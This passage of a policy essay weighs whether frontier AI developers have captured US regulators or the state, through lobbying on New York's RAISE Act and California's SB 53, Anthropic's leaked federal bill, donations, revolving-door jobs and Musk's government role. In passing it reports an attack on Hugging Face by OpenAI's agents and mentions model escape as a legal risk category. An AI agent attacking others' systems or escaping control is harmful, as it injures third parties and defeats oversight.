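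The industry also campaigned against the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000, according to Transformer. It spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the bill, and Google displayed them more than six million times. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator supported a campaign for a veto. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on similar bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Gounardes recalled feeling "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the final negotiations.

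It is harder to show that any of this changed Hochul's mind. The industry had already lobbied the legislature and lost, so lobbying alone did not guarantee success. Hochul had also blocked earlier bills to restrict AI, which suggests that she was sceptical before this campaign began. She had her own reason to copy California, because two large states with the same rules could present them as a national benchmark while Congress did nothing. Donations are inconclusive evidence too, because both opponents and supporters of the bill held fundraisers for her, and one that Bores co-hosted brought in nearly $250,000.

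Still, Carpenter and Moss ask only whether the industry's action plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Here the industry asked for a particular text and the governor proposed it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) states that lobbyists "were able to negotiate changes". Hochul's wish for uniform rules was also one of the industry's main arguments, so the two explanations overlap. If her office released correspondence showing that she had settled on California's text before the industry suggested it, the charge would largely fail.

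Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires the shift to be consistent or repeated. California's lawmakers had narrowed the definition of a reportable incident in the same way a few months earlier, which makes two instances. But New York copied California's wording, so the two instances are not fully independent.

The case for regulatory capture is therefore plausible, but it depends on the safety standard, and the causal step remains unproven. Any capture would be weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because New Yorkers are probably better off with the amended law than with none. The charge also fits some companies better than others. Bores says he sent early drafts to the leading AI companies, and that some of them gave substantive responses while venture capital firms declined to negotiate over the text. Investors and trade groups ran most of the visible campaign against the bill, so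 blaming "the frontier developers" as a group overlooks that difference.

### Defeats that leave no record

A record of bills can make an industry look weaker than it is. Legislators who expect a fight may leave out a clause or never write the bill, and the record then shows no defeat for the supporters. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this argument in 1962, when they called the power to keep issues off the agenda a second face of power. Gilens and Page's data have the same gap, since pollsters rarely ask about laws that nobody has proposed. Baumgartner's data do too, because each of the 98 issues had at least one lobbyist working on it.

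AI policy offers some support for the argument. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener came back with a bill that left out the state board and the duties before training, so legislators had no chance to vote them down. The audits in SB 53 were also removed before the final vote. In New York, leading AI companies saw a draft of the RAISE Act about five months before its sponsors introduced it, and committees amended it twice before it passed. The June text may therefore already have included concessions. If so, a comparison that starts there understates the industry's gains.

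Outsiders often cannot check whether developers got the laws they wanted. The San Francisco Public Press asked for Wiener's correspondence with industry about SB 53, but the legislature refused to release it, citing an exemption in California's open-records law.

However, critics cannot count every missing bill as a victory for developers. Legislators drop most ideas because they lack time, votes or interest. Developers also have unrecorded defeats, when they decide that a proposal they would like has no chance. Some of the provisions they supposedly blocked have also come back. The House draft of 2026 included audits twice a year, and OpenAI has endorsed audits in Illinois. A company with firm control over the agenda would not have let audits return within a year.

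Early drafts would help show how much this hidden influence matters. If Bores published the versions he sent to companies, along with their comments, researchers could trace each clause from the first draft to the final law and see which changes followed a company's request. They could also ask legislators in states that abandoned a frontier AI bill why they gave up. Giving up because of the attacks on Bores would be evidence of agenda control, but giving up to wait for Congress to act would not.

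The existing evidence shows that developers can count on softening a bill more than on any other outcome. In October 2025, people close to the New York negotiations told Transformer that a veto was unlikely but that Hochul might weaken the bill under industry pressure, and two months later she did. These sources could predict the direction of the changes, but not that lawmakers would save the 72-hour deadline and lose the ban on unsafe releases.

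## Is the influence hidden, and are officials privately rewarded?

The California legislature refused to release its correspondence with industry about SB 53. Such secrecy makes a charge of capture hard to test, but it does not turn lobbying into state capture under the narrow definition, which requires an illicit payment to an official.

Hellman and colleagues at the World Bank described the reward as private payments, while Hellman and Kaufmann, in a shorter article on the same survey, wrote of "illicit private gains". A gain could be a promised job or a gift of shares, so the second wording covers more of what an AI company can offer. But the gain still has to be illicit and come from the firm.

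### What the public can see

Developers do much of their lobbying publicly. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", so readers could see that the law would place little burden on the company. Companies also testify at hearings and file lobbying reports.

Other activities are lawful but mostly invisible. A federal lobbying report has to list issues and, where practicable, bill numbers. It does not have to name the legislators the lobbyists met or include any text they handed over. A company can also give money to a non-profit group that need not publish its donors, and the exemption for enforcement contacts hides more lobbying. Lobbying becomes illicit when, for example, a company bribes an official or makes a campaign donation in someone else's name.

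### Anthropic's confidential bill

The clearest view of lawful but undisclosed lobbying over AI came on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a leaked confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had already introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, based on the House draft they released in June. Both texts would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk and would override state laws on frontier AI. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's version much weaker.

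Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

To block the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and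 the public.

The draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Critics objected most to the auditors and the court procedure. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. This flaw is serious because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for auditors under the draft. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available.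 A judge might consider the second harm anyway, but a developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had left it out on purpose.

The thresholds would also have excluded the year's most prominent incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Nobody died, and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. Under the draft, a court could have acted only if the department had shown that something much worse was imminent.

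Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. He attributed the weaknesses to Anthropic's wish to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon in court, so its fear of government abuse had a real basis. But a rule that protects Anthropic from unfair orders also makes it harder for the government to impose justified orders on any other developer.

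### The private text and the public position

Anthropic had published a policy framework in June 2026, so the leak allows a rare comparison of a developer's private and public arguments. Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as its own proposal. Its other main demand, according to a headline in The Next Web, was that governments have the power to block dangerous AI deployments.

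Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Cimino's statement and disputes it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

| Subject | Public position | Leaked draft | Cimino's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Keep them unless a federal law is at least as rigorous as Anthropic's framework | Override several of them and stop states from suspending models | Anthropic will revise the wording to give states a clearer role, for example in setting standards for evaluators |
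| Blocking a model | Government should have the power | Only a court can do it, at the department's request | The power needs protection against abuse, but the bar must not be too high to use |
| Size of the risk | Binding rules for catastrophic risks | More than 50 people or $1 billion | California's law uses these figures, which probably need another look |

The private draft included a power to block models, so it was partly consistent with the framework. But it went further on preemption than the public position did, and Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough".

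He compared the court procedure to how governments handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that US workplace safety law lets a court issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He would let the government block a model first and have the developer challenge the order afterwards. His proposal would protect the public better in an emergency, but it would give more power to an administration that wanted to punish a company.

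Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with "a small number of congressional offices". On 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a slightly different account, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He agreed that some offices had asked for the text, but said his team had exceeded its task by producing a complete document with overly broad language on preemption. He had not read it. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, and that he would personally take part in lobbying over the coming months.

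If congressional offices did ask for the text, the episode closely fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists subsidise the work of legislators who already agree with them. Outsiders cannot confirm the request, because Anthropic has not named the offices.

Legislators also draft in private. LawAI describes the Obernolte-Trahan text as the product of months of intense negotiation between the two members, who then published it as a discussion draft for comment before introducing it. Anthropic's text reached legislators without first being published for comment. After critics saw the leaked draft, the company promised changes within three days. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that the company, long seen as promoting safety, was now on the defensive.

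The draft is an example of hidden influence but not of state capture in the narrow sense, because the published accounts describe no payment or other reward to any legislator. It is not regulatory capture either, because Carpenter and Moss require an actual shift in policy, and Congress has not adopted any of the draft. If clauses from the draft later appear in a statute, the leaked text will help researchers trace them to the company.

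### Advocacy groups and their funders

A developer can also leave legislators unsure who is behind an argument. In January 2026 OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media announced a joint California ballot measure on children's use of AI. That spring *The San Francisco Standard* reported that OpenAI was funding the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, and that some child-safety groups the coalition approached had not known this. The omission is less serious because OpenAI's support for the policy was already public. Still, a legislator is likely to trust a letter from a children's coalition more than the same letter from OpenAI, and the groups needed to know who was paying to decide properly whether to lend their names.

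Meta has a longer history of this. The American Edge Project, which started in 2020, campaigns against regulation that it says would weaken American technology companies, and it has since applied the argument to AI and competition with China. Its first tax return showed a single contribution of $4 million, which *The Washington Post* traced to Facebook, as Meta was then called. Facebook had confirmed at the start that it was helping to set up the group, but the public learned only later that the group, which presented itself as a broad coalition, had begun with one donor.

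Such questions are hard to settle because some political groups do not have to disclose their donors. OpenAI denies giving directly to Leading the Future, a super PAC whose public filings would show such a gift. A gift to Build American AI, a non-profit allied with Leading the Future, would not have to be disclosed. On the other side of the debate, Public First Action, a non-profit that Anthropic supports, does not have to name its other donors either.

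None of this is a payment to an official. It may still matter for regulatory capture, because an official who hears the same argument from several apparently independent groups may overestimate how many people agree with it.

### Campaign contributions

Campaign money is the most visible of the possible rewards. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. That December Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws. Brockman said the couple's political donations reflected support for policies that advance American innovation.

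The timing proves little, since the White House proposed in July 2025, before the couple made the gift, to steer federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. The donation does not meet the narrow definition, because it appears in public filings and the super PAC is not allowed to give the money to Trump. To show bribery, prosecutors would need evidence of an agreement to exchange the money for an official act.

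The World Bank research gives some support to a wider definition of state capture that includes legal contributions. The 1999 survey asked managers about illicit contributions, but Kaufmann later described the item as "contributions paid by private interests to political parties and election campaigns". Under that definition, the Brockmans' gift would be relevant evidence, but so would much of American campaign finance. The wider definition therefore cannot distinguish AI companies from other industries with money to spend.

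### Jobs after office

A company can reward an official with a job after they leave office. Elizabeth Kelly led the US AI Safety Institute when it signed agreements in August 2024 to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. She left the institute in February 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards to work on socially beneficial uses of its models. Her institute could not fine a developer or ban a model, so it had less to offer than a regulator would. She also had skills that any developer would want. Calling the job a private reward would require evidence that Anthropic promised it or hinted at it while she could still do something for the company in return.

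As British prime minister, Rishi Sunak hosted the first global AI safety summit in 2023 and set up the government's AI Safety Institute. In October 2025, 15 months after he left office, he became an adviser to both Microsoft and Anthropic. The committee that reviewed such appointments at the time warned that these two could appear to offer unfair access and influence, and told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded.

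People also move in the other direction, or work for the government while industry pays them. In 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI specialists in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which said the companies had no control over the specialists. The money paid for expertise that the offices lacked, and it went to staff rather than to the senators.

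Personal connections are clearly worth money to lobbyists. Kaufmann calls revolving-door lobbyists possible "enablers" of state capture. He cites a 2012 study by Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, which found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. If clients had been paying only for expertise, the senator's departure should have made little difference. The study does not show that the senators received anything.

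American law restricts some of these moves. Former senators may not lobby Congress for two years, and an executive official who is negotiating for a job with a company must normally stay out of decisions that affect it. Rewards that nobody promised are harder for the law to restrict. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a federal bribery statute covering state and local officials does not forbid gratuities given after an official act without a prior agreement, though state law may still forbid them. The ruling shows how much the meaning of "illicit" depends on judges and legislators, a problem that Kaufmann and Vicente address with their idea of legal corruption.

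### Officials who own AI investments

Officials may also gain from a rule because of assets they already own. The best-known case is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He served as a special government employee, a status that lets someone work for the government part of the year and keep an outside job.

Federal law generally bars executive officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the rule if it considers the interest too small to affect the official's judgement. The White House gave Sacks waivers for cryptocurrency and AI. In November 2025 *The New York Times* counted 708 technology investments that he still held, directly or through his firm, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that the claim of a conflict of interest was false,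 and that he had followed the ethics rules, sold the investments officials told him to sell, and lost money by serving.

Sacks's investments give him a private interest in policy, possibly a large one. This does not meet the narrow definition, because he brought the investments with him and no developer gave them to him as a reward. The waivers also made his participation lawful. EconoTimes notes that Sacks has argued that safety rules could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily. Such rules could plausibly reduce the value of a venture capitalist's investments, but Sacks may also believe the argument, and many people without investments make it.

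The case fits later definitions better, since scholars now accept that a captor may hold public office. Kaufmann describes a database by the economist Mara Faccio that counts a company as politically connected if a minister, a member of parliament or a head of state is one of its top officers or large shareholders. These companies were more likely than others to receive a bailout. A similar test would cover a member of Congress who owned enough of a company. Members may hold shares in AI companies while voting on AI bills, and the conflict-of-interest law that applied to Sacks does not apply to them, though they must report most trades within 45 days.

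### Gifts to causes that officeholders favour

A company that cannot legally pay a politician can still give to something the politician cares about. Sam Altman gave $1 million of his own money to President Trump's second inaugural fund, and Amazon, Google and Meta each gave the same amount. Altman said he was eager to support Trump's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. When two Democratic senators asked what the gift was for, he replied that it was personal and that they had never questioned his donations to Democrats.

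The legal settlements of 2025 come closer to a private payment. Trump had sued Meta and YouTube, which Google owns, for suspending his accounts after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Meta settled in January 2025 for $25 million, with about $22 million going to his presidential library. YouTube settled that September for $24.5 million, with $22 million going to a new White House ballroom. Neither company admitted wrongdoing.

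In both cases a company with business before the government paid to settle a lawsuit that the president himself had brought, and most of the money went to a project associated with him. A library or a ballroom is arguably a private gain under Hellman and Kaufmann's wording. But the companies paid openly, and settling a lawsuit is a lawful reason to pay. To call either settlement state capture, a critic would have to show that it was a pretext and tie it to a particular rule. That would be difficult because both companies also had a stake in antitrust cases, tariffs and many other federal decisions.

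### Which definitions fit

No bribe appears in any of these cases, so none of them meets the narrow definition. This doesn't prove that no developer has bribed anyone, because people who pay bribes try to leave no record. But anyone alleging state capture in the original sense has to identify a specific payment or gain.

Legal corruption better describes the super PAC gift, the settlements and the waivers. In each case the law permits an arrangement that could give a wealthy person or company undue influence, but it is still uncertain whether the arrangement did so. Kaufmann's later description of state capture as "undue influence" over laws and institutions at society's expense also requires no payment, but the critic must still show that the influence was undue.

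Regulatory capture requires neither secrecy nor a reward. The amendments to the RAISE Act would be just as strong a case of regulatory capture if every meeting had been public and no company had donated money. Secrecy matters here mainly because it hides evidence of what caused the amendments.

### What disclosure could settle

The easiest reform would be to publish any bill text that a lobbyist gives a legislator, along with the names of the offices that received it. The European Parliament already requires the members who lead work on a bill to list the outside organisations that gave them input. Congress could delay publication for a few weeks so that staff could still test ideas in private. This rule would have exposed Anthropic's draft without a leak, and would let researchers compare what lobbyists requested with the final law.

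Advocacy groups could name their large donors when they lobby or run advertisements about a bill. This would probably settle the dispute over who funds Leading the Future's allies. It would also put some donors at risk of harassment, so the disclosure threshold should be high enough to exclude ordinary supporters. The government could promptly publish each ethics waiver, with a list of the companies concerned, and departing officials could disclose when they first discussed a job with a developer. The date would often show whether they were still making decisions about the company at the time.

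Kaufmann describes another way to measure unequal influence, without having to find a payment. In a 2002 survey, researchers asked managers how much influence various groups had on recent laws that affected their business. They defined "crony bias" as the difference between the influence of people with close ties to political leaders and that of the firm's own trade association. Researchers could put similar questions to small AI companies, unions and safety groups after each major AI law. The answers would be opinions, but they would cover informal access that doesn't appear in any filing.

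Nobody discloses bribery voluntarily, so finding it would take a reason to suspect a particular official and investigators who can demand bank records and private messages.

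## How much of the state does the influence reach?

A critic who cannot find a bribe can still argue that frontier developers have captured the state because their influence reaches so many parts of it. Scholars of state capture also use scale to distinguish it from regulatory capture. Dávid-Barrett describes state capture as broader because the captors bend "core state functions", such as rewriting the constitution, appointing officials and distributing public money, not just the rules for one industry.

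Her three pillars help to judge how far the developers' influence extends. The table pairs an example of each from a captured state with a hypothetical AI equivalent.

| Pillar | Example | What an AI equivalent would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Formation of law and policy | Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán rewrote the constitution and restricted the constitutional court | A developer rewrites election law to keep its allies in office |
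| Implementation | South Africa's Gupta family won dubious contracts from state companies | A developer chooses the officials who buy its models |
| Accountability | Sri Lanka's government under the Rajapaksa family stopped the anti-corruption agency from opening investigations | A developer gets a regulator stripped of its power to investigate AI companies |

Developers would not have to do all of this to count as captors, because captors choose the mechanisms that suit a country's weak points. But Dávid-Barrett requires captors to bend these functions consistently, intentionally and through their own actions.

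### Policy beyond AI law

Developers need data, electricity and chips, and they lobby over the laws on all three.

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House to protect their ability to train models on copyrighted work. That July President Trump said that nobody could run a successful AI programme while paying for every article and book a model learned from. His remark did not change the law, and the courts have been less accommodating. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

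The companies and the government mostly want the same thing on energy. President Biden offered federal land for AI data centres in January 2025, and President Trump ordered faster permits for them six months later. Both presidents wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, so these decisions are weak evidence of capture. OpenAI had less success when it asked for financial support. In October 2025 it urged the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to data centres and electrical equipment. Days later its finance chief suggested that the government might back the company's borrowing, then withdrew the remark after an outcry. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

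Developers have even less influence over export controls. Anthropic wanted the Commerce Department to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule, its limits on chip exports, but the department decided to rescind it. The chipmaker Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips to China, did better. Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism* reports that the government banned exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the ban by August, on condition that Nvidia and its rival AMD give it a share of the revenue.

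Developers lobby well beyond AI safety law, but mostly over things they need to build and sell models, just as steelmakers lobby over energy and tariffs.

Election spending comes closer to a core function of the state, because it affects who governs. Dávid-Barrett lists elections among the main targets of the first pillar. But the captors she describes rig elections or change the rules to stay in power. AI money pays for advertisements on both sides, under rules the developers did not write.

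### Contracts and appointments

Dávid-Barrett calls procurement one of the main tools of state capture and reports that governments in OECD countries spend on average about 30% of their budgets on it. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Captors usually steer contracts towards one favoured group, but these went to four companies that compete fiercely with each other. The awards may still have disadvantaged smaller suppliers.

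The developers also offered their products to civilian agencies for almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1, Google 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. These prices save taxpayers money at first, but an agency that has built its work around one chatbot may find it expensive to leave when the price rises. A supplier could gain considerable power over an agency this way without corrupting anyone.

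Researchers have a method for checking whether contracts are going to cronies. In a study of Hungary described by Kaufmann, Mihály Fazekas and István János Tóth looked for warning signs in public tenders, such as very short deadlines for bids. They treated dense clusters of buyers and suppliers with many such signs as the captured part of the state. Researchers could do the same for federal AI contracts.

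Appointments give the companies access to officials, but there is little evidence that they give them control. Sacks's investments raise a question of private interest, but no frontier developer employed him. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, and OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil. They kept their company jobs while advising the Army on technology. This relationship is unusually close, and a competitor could reasonably object to it, but it is still far from the Guptas' alleged power to offer someone the finance ministry.

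The dismissal of Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, looks more suspicious. On 9 May 2025 the office published a draft report concluding that some commercial AI training went beyond what copyright law allows without permission. Trump fired her the next day. Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman, linked the dismissal to her refusal to "rubber-stamp" Elon Musk's plans to train AI on copyrighted works. But Trump had fired her superior, the Librarian of Congress, two days before Perlmutter, so he may have wanted control of the whole institution. No public evidence shows that a developer asked for either dismissal. An appeals court let Perlmutter return to work that September while her lawsuit continued.

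### Courts, watchdogs, the press and critics

Developers have not disabled the institutions that hold them to account. Regulators in the United States and Europe questioned them in 2026, and judges have ruled against them in copyright cases. One of those regulators, the FTC, became less independent in March 2025, when Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners. A developer the president favours could eventually benefit from that, but nobody has shown that developers sought the removals.

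Captors often buy news outlets or threaten their income. OpenAI pays several publishers to license their articles, which could make editors reluctant to offend it, and in April 2026 it bought TBPN, an online talk show about the tech business. Yet *The New York Times* has been suing OpenAI since 2023 and still investigates it, and Politico published Anthropic's confidential bill.

OpenAI's treatment of its critics is more troubling. In August 2025, while California legislators were considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who was campaigning for the bill. Calvin said the subpoena demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. NBC News later reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it.

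OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were working with Musk. Calvin replied that Musk had not funded Encode.

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about money, but it is a weak explanation for the demand for messages about SB 53, a bill that had nothing to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Some of the groups had also taken no part in the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

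The episode may have discouraged some small groups from criticising the company, because answering a subpoena takes money and time. Tyler Johnston, who runs one of the groups, said insurers had refused to cover it because of the dispute. But in Dávid-Barrett's account, captors use the power of government against civil society, for example by banning foreign donations or making it hard for groups to register. OpenAI instead used a procedure open to anyone involved in an American lawsuit. Calvin objected to the demand and kept campaigning, and the legislature passed SB 53 within weeks.

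### Elon Musk's two roles

Musk's position in 2025 is the strongest case for calling a developer's influence state capture. He owned xAI, SpaceX and much of Tesla, and had given more than $250 million to help elect Trump. From January to May 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal staff and cancelled contracts. Just Security's *Is the U.S. Becoming a Captured State?* points out that he had no statutory authority or oversight in this role. The White House said Musk would decide for himself when a conflict of interest required him to step aside.

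Soon after the 2024 election, Ismail applied Dávid-Barrett's framework in *Is state capture coming to the United States?* and found evidence for the first two pillars. The evidence for the second was thin, because Musk had not yet taken up the post and Ismail relied on billionaires' use of their media companies, which fits better under accountability. Ismail also drew a parallel that soon looked more apt, with the capture of South Africa's tax authority, which had begun with partisan appointments and a restructuring that its leaders presented as a way to save money.

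By February 2025, The Conversation's *Is Elon Musk taking over the US government?* had used DOGE to explain how state capture works. Raw Story's *Not 'run-of-the-mill' corruption* reports that Tyler McBrien also made the charge of state capture in *The New York Times*. In May, Democracy for Sale's *This is what Elon wanted* accused Musk of treating the government as his "personal fiefdom" and securing billions in state contracts for his companies.

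Musk's role fits the second pillar best. DOGE cut staff who assessed self-driving cars at the road safety agency while Tesla was trying to sell such cars. Reuters reported that DOGE was using a version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to analyse government data. A former Pentagon employee told NBC News that officials had not been discussing xAI for the $200 million contracts when he left in March 2025, but the company received one that July. These facts justify an investigation but do not settle its outcome, because the Pentagon could have had good reasons to add another supplier, and Musk had already left the government and quarrelled with Trump by the time of the award.

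The case is weak evidence about AI developers as a group. Musk was suing OpenAI, and he mocked its Stargate data centre project when Trump announced it at the White House. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, he later tried to block an OpenAI project in the United Arab Emirates unless xAI could join, but the administration went ahead anyway. If Musk had captured part of the state, other developers were probably among those harmed. Most of the alleged benefits also concerned satellites, rockets and cars, not AI.

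His power also depended on his personal relationship with the president. Jacobin's *With Trump vs. Musk, Capitalist Democracy Reaches a New Low* (2025) described the two men trading insults in June, days after Musk left. An industry that had captured the executive branch would not lose its position because one owner fell out with the president. The episode does show a weakness in American safeguards, however. The owner of a frontier developer could direct cuts at agencies that regulated his companies and judge his own conflicts of interest, and another owner could do the same.

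### The State Capture Index

Kaufmann's State Capture Index offers a way to compare countries. It runs from 1996 to 2022 and combines 19 variables into three components:

*State Capture Index* = (*R* + *P* + *E*) / 3

*R* measures corruption in the legislature, the courts, the executive and the media, along with the independence of the highest court. *P* covers political access and policy, including vote buying, the disclosure of campaign donations and whether the rich hold more political power. *E* covers conditions that make capture easier, such as weak governance and a high concentration of income and wealth. Kaufmann averages the data over three-year periods and converts each component to a percentile rank, so a high score means a country looks more captured than most others.

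The US score rose substantially over the period and caught up with Chile's, which had started higher. It climbed sharply after Trump first took office in 2017 and began to fall after he left. Kaufmann also found a particularly wide gap between the US scores for state capture and ordinary corruption, which fits the idea that powerful Americans mostly gain undue influence by legal means.

The index cannot show whether AI companies contributed. It gives each country one score per period, has no data on companies or industries, and ends in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. None of its 19 variables measures lobbying. Inequality accounts for about a sixth of the score, so a country can look more captured because its rich became richer, regardless of what they did in politics. A country's percentile rank can also rise because other countries improved. Kaufmann warns against reading much into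 differences of less than five to eight points, and in a 2025 lecture, *From Corruption to Governance to the 'Elephant in the Room'*, he called the index preliminary.

The trend may have worsened since. The United States scored 64 out of 100 on Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index for 2025, its lowest score yet, according to IBTimes UK's *US Posts Worst-Ever Corruption Score of 64*. But the index measures perceived corruption in the public sector rather than capture, and it does not separate out AI companies.

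A study of Russia that Kaufmann reviews suggests a better method. Irina Slinko and colleagues counted regional laws that gave individual firms special treatment, and measured capture by the share that went to the five firms that received the most. A researcher could count the tax breaks, permits and exemptions that American governments have given to each AI company, and compare the results with those for other industries of similar size.

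### When the government has the upper hand

In 2026 the federal government used its power against a leading developer, Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that on 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that this label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

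Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that the majority thought the department had enough grounds to see a national security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems.

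A defender of the Pentagon could argue that Anthropic was the one attempting capture, because it was trying to dictate how the military operates, which is a core function of the state. The government's lawyer warned the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer answered that a government that distrusted the company could stop buying from it. This answer is persuasive because a supplier that refuses to sell for two purposes leaves its customer free to go elsewhere. The Pentagon did so after the dispute, when it struck a new deal with OpenAI, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

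OpenAI gained from its rival's punishment, but it said publicly that Anthropic should not receive the designation. Calling this capture by OpenAI would require evidence that the company had privately sought the ban.

State capture could be real in the United States without AI developers being the captors. *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?*, a 2025 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that state capture of business threatens democracy more directly than business capture of the state. Kaufmann also distinguishes capture of the state by private interests from capture by the state's own leaders. In *How public institutions become captured*, a 2026 episode of the podcast In Pursuit of Development, Dávid-Barrett said she saw "a lot of evidence of state capture in the United States", though also resistance to it. She pointed to the centralisation of power in the executive and attacks on the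 bodies that check it. Just Security's comparison identifies the president, his family and his associates as the main beneficiaries.

### One industry or the whole state?

Developers have considerable influence over AI law and some over copyright, energy and trade. Influence on this scale is consistent with regulatory capture, or at most with what the OECD calls policy capture, across several related fields. Developers do not control appointments, and neither judges nor law enforcers depend on them. Musk briefly had wider power, but he used it partly against other developers.

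Scholars disagree about how broad influence must be to count as state capture. Kaufmann said in 2025 that state capture can be "confined or broad in scope", and his list of targets includes individual sectors such as finance and natural resources. AI could be another. Dávid-Barrett, however, considers influence confined to a few policies that affect one industry too narrow to qualify.

Government dependence on the developers' models could change this assessment. When Hegseth barred Anthropic, he gave the Pentagon six months to move to another provider, and several rivals were able to take over. If the armed forces, tax authorities and courts came to rely on a single developer they could not replace, that company could make demands of the state far beyond the rules on AI.
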